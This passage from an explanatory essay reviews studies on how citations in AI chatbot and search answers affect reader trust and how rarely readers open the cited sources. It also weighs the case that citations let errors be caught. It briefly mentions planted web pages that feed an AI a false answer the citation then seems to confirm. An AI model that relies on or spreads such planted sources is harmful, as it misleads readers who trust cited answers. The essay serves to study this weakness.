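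On *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare answers from models with web search, citations that supported a claim raised an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the study's scale, and irrelevant citations raised it by 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five, which were either relevant or taken at random from earlier questions. Readers trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. When readers checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than those without citations (averages of 7.55 and 7.73 out of 10, respectively).

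But few readers in that experiment checked the citations. They hovered over a citation, which revealed its address, for only 9.8% of the answers that had one. Other studies also found low rates. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, without mentioning the references. The students clicked on ChatGPT's references most often, but still only about 12% of the time.

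People click on cited sources even less often in everyday searching. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview, Google's generated summary of the results, on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. The researchers probably missed some clicks, because they counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, after the searches. Many searches also don't require checking a source.

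People describe themselves as more careful than the low click rates suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 94.7% said they checked answers at least some of the time, though not always. Looking at the sources was one of the most common methods. Both findings can be true, because "some of the time" may mean rarely. In the same researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, source labels and confidence ratings had a small effect on first impressions. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, but people who ask a chatbot a real question usually have only their first impression to go on.

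Opening the sources helps to some extent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which 308 people received difficult yes-or-no questions with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. When the AI gave only its answer, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. The sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 participants never opened one.

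When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources. Even those who opened a source did worse than a coin toss. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, and the AI's answers reinforced the mistake.

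Readers who know the subject may look more closely at citations. On *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers about scientific literature, users preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyzed votes from the same platform and found that answers with more citations were slightly less likely to win, while those with more varied citations were slightly more likely to.

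### The defenders' reply

Defenders of citations can accept all of this and still prefer a cited answer. Readers can find an error by checking the citation, whereas someone who doubts an uncited answer has to start the research from scratch. Nakano and colleagues made this case for WebGPT, whose users could check its sources and judge the facts themselves. If one reader finds that the page about wings is an advertising slogan, others can confirm the mistake in seconds.

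The reply works best when the problem is visible on the page. A reader can see from the date that an atlas is old, or from a novel's title that a fireman is fictional. It works less well for a planted page that looks like any other trade publication, because opening that page would seem to confirm the false answer. None of the studies above tested readers who opened a page that supported a false answer. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions, the sources were real and mostly accurate, so opening them could correct the AI. Even when a page is planted, a suspicious reader can use the citation to find which page to investigate.

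How the interface presents a citation also matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, distinguishes features that make checking easier from those that only make an answer look more authoritative. A row of small citation numbers can add authority to an answer that nobody checks. A quotation beside the claim makes checking easier, and people interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they preferred excerpts for this reason.

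Whether citations protect readers therefore depends on how many people check them. If almost nobody does, citations mainly increase trust in right and wrong answers alike. A developer can help by having someone check a sample of answers before readers see them. That person should spend most of their time on claims that would cause harm if false, and should look beyond the cited page.
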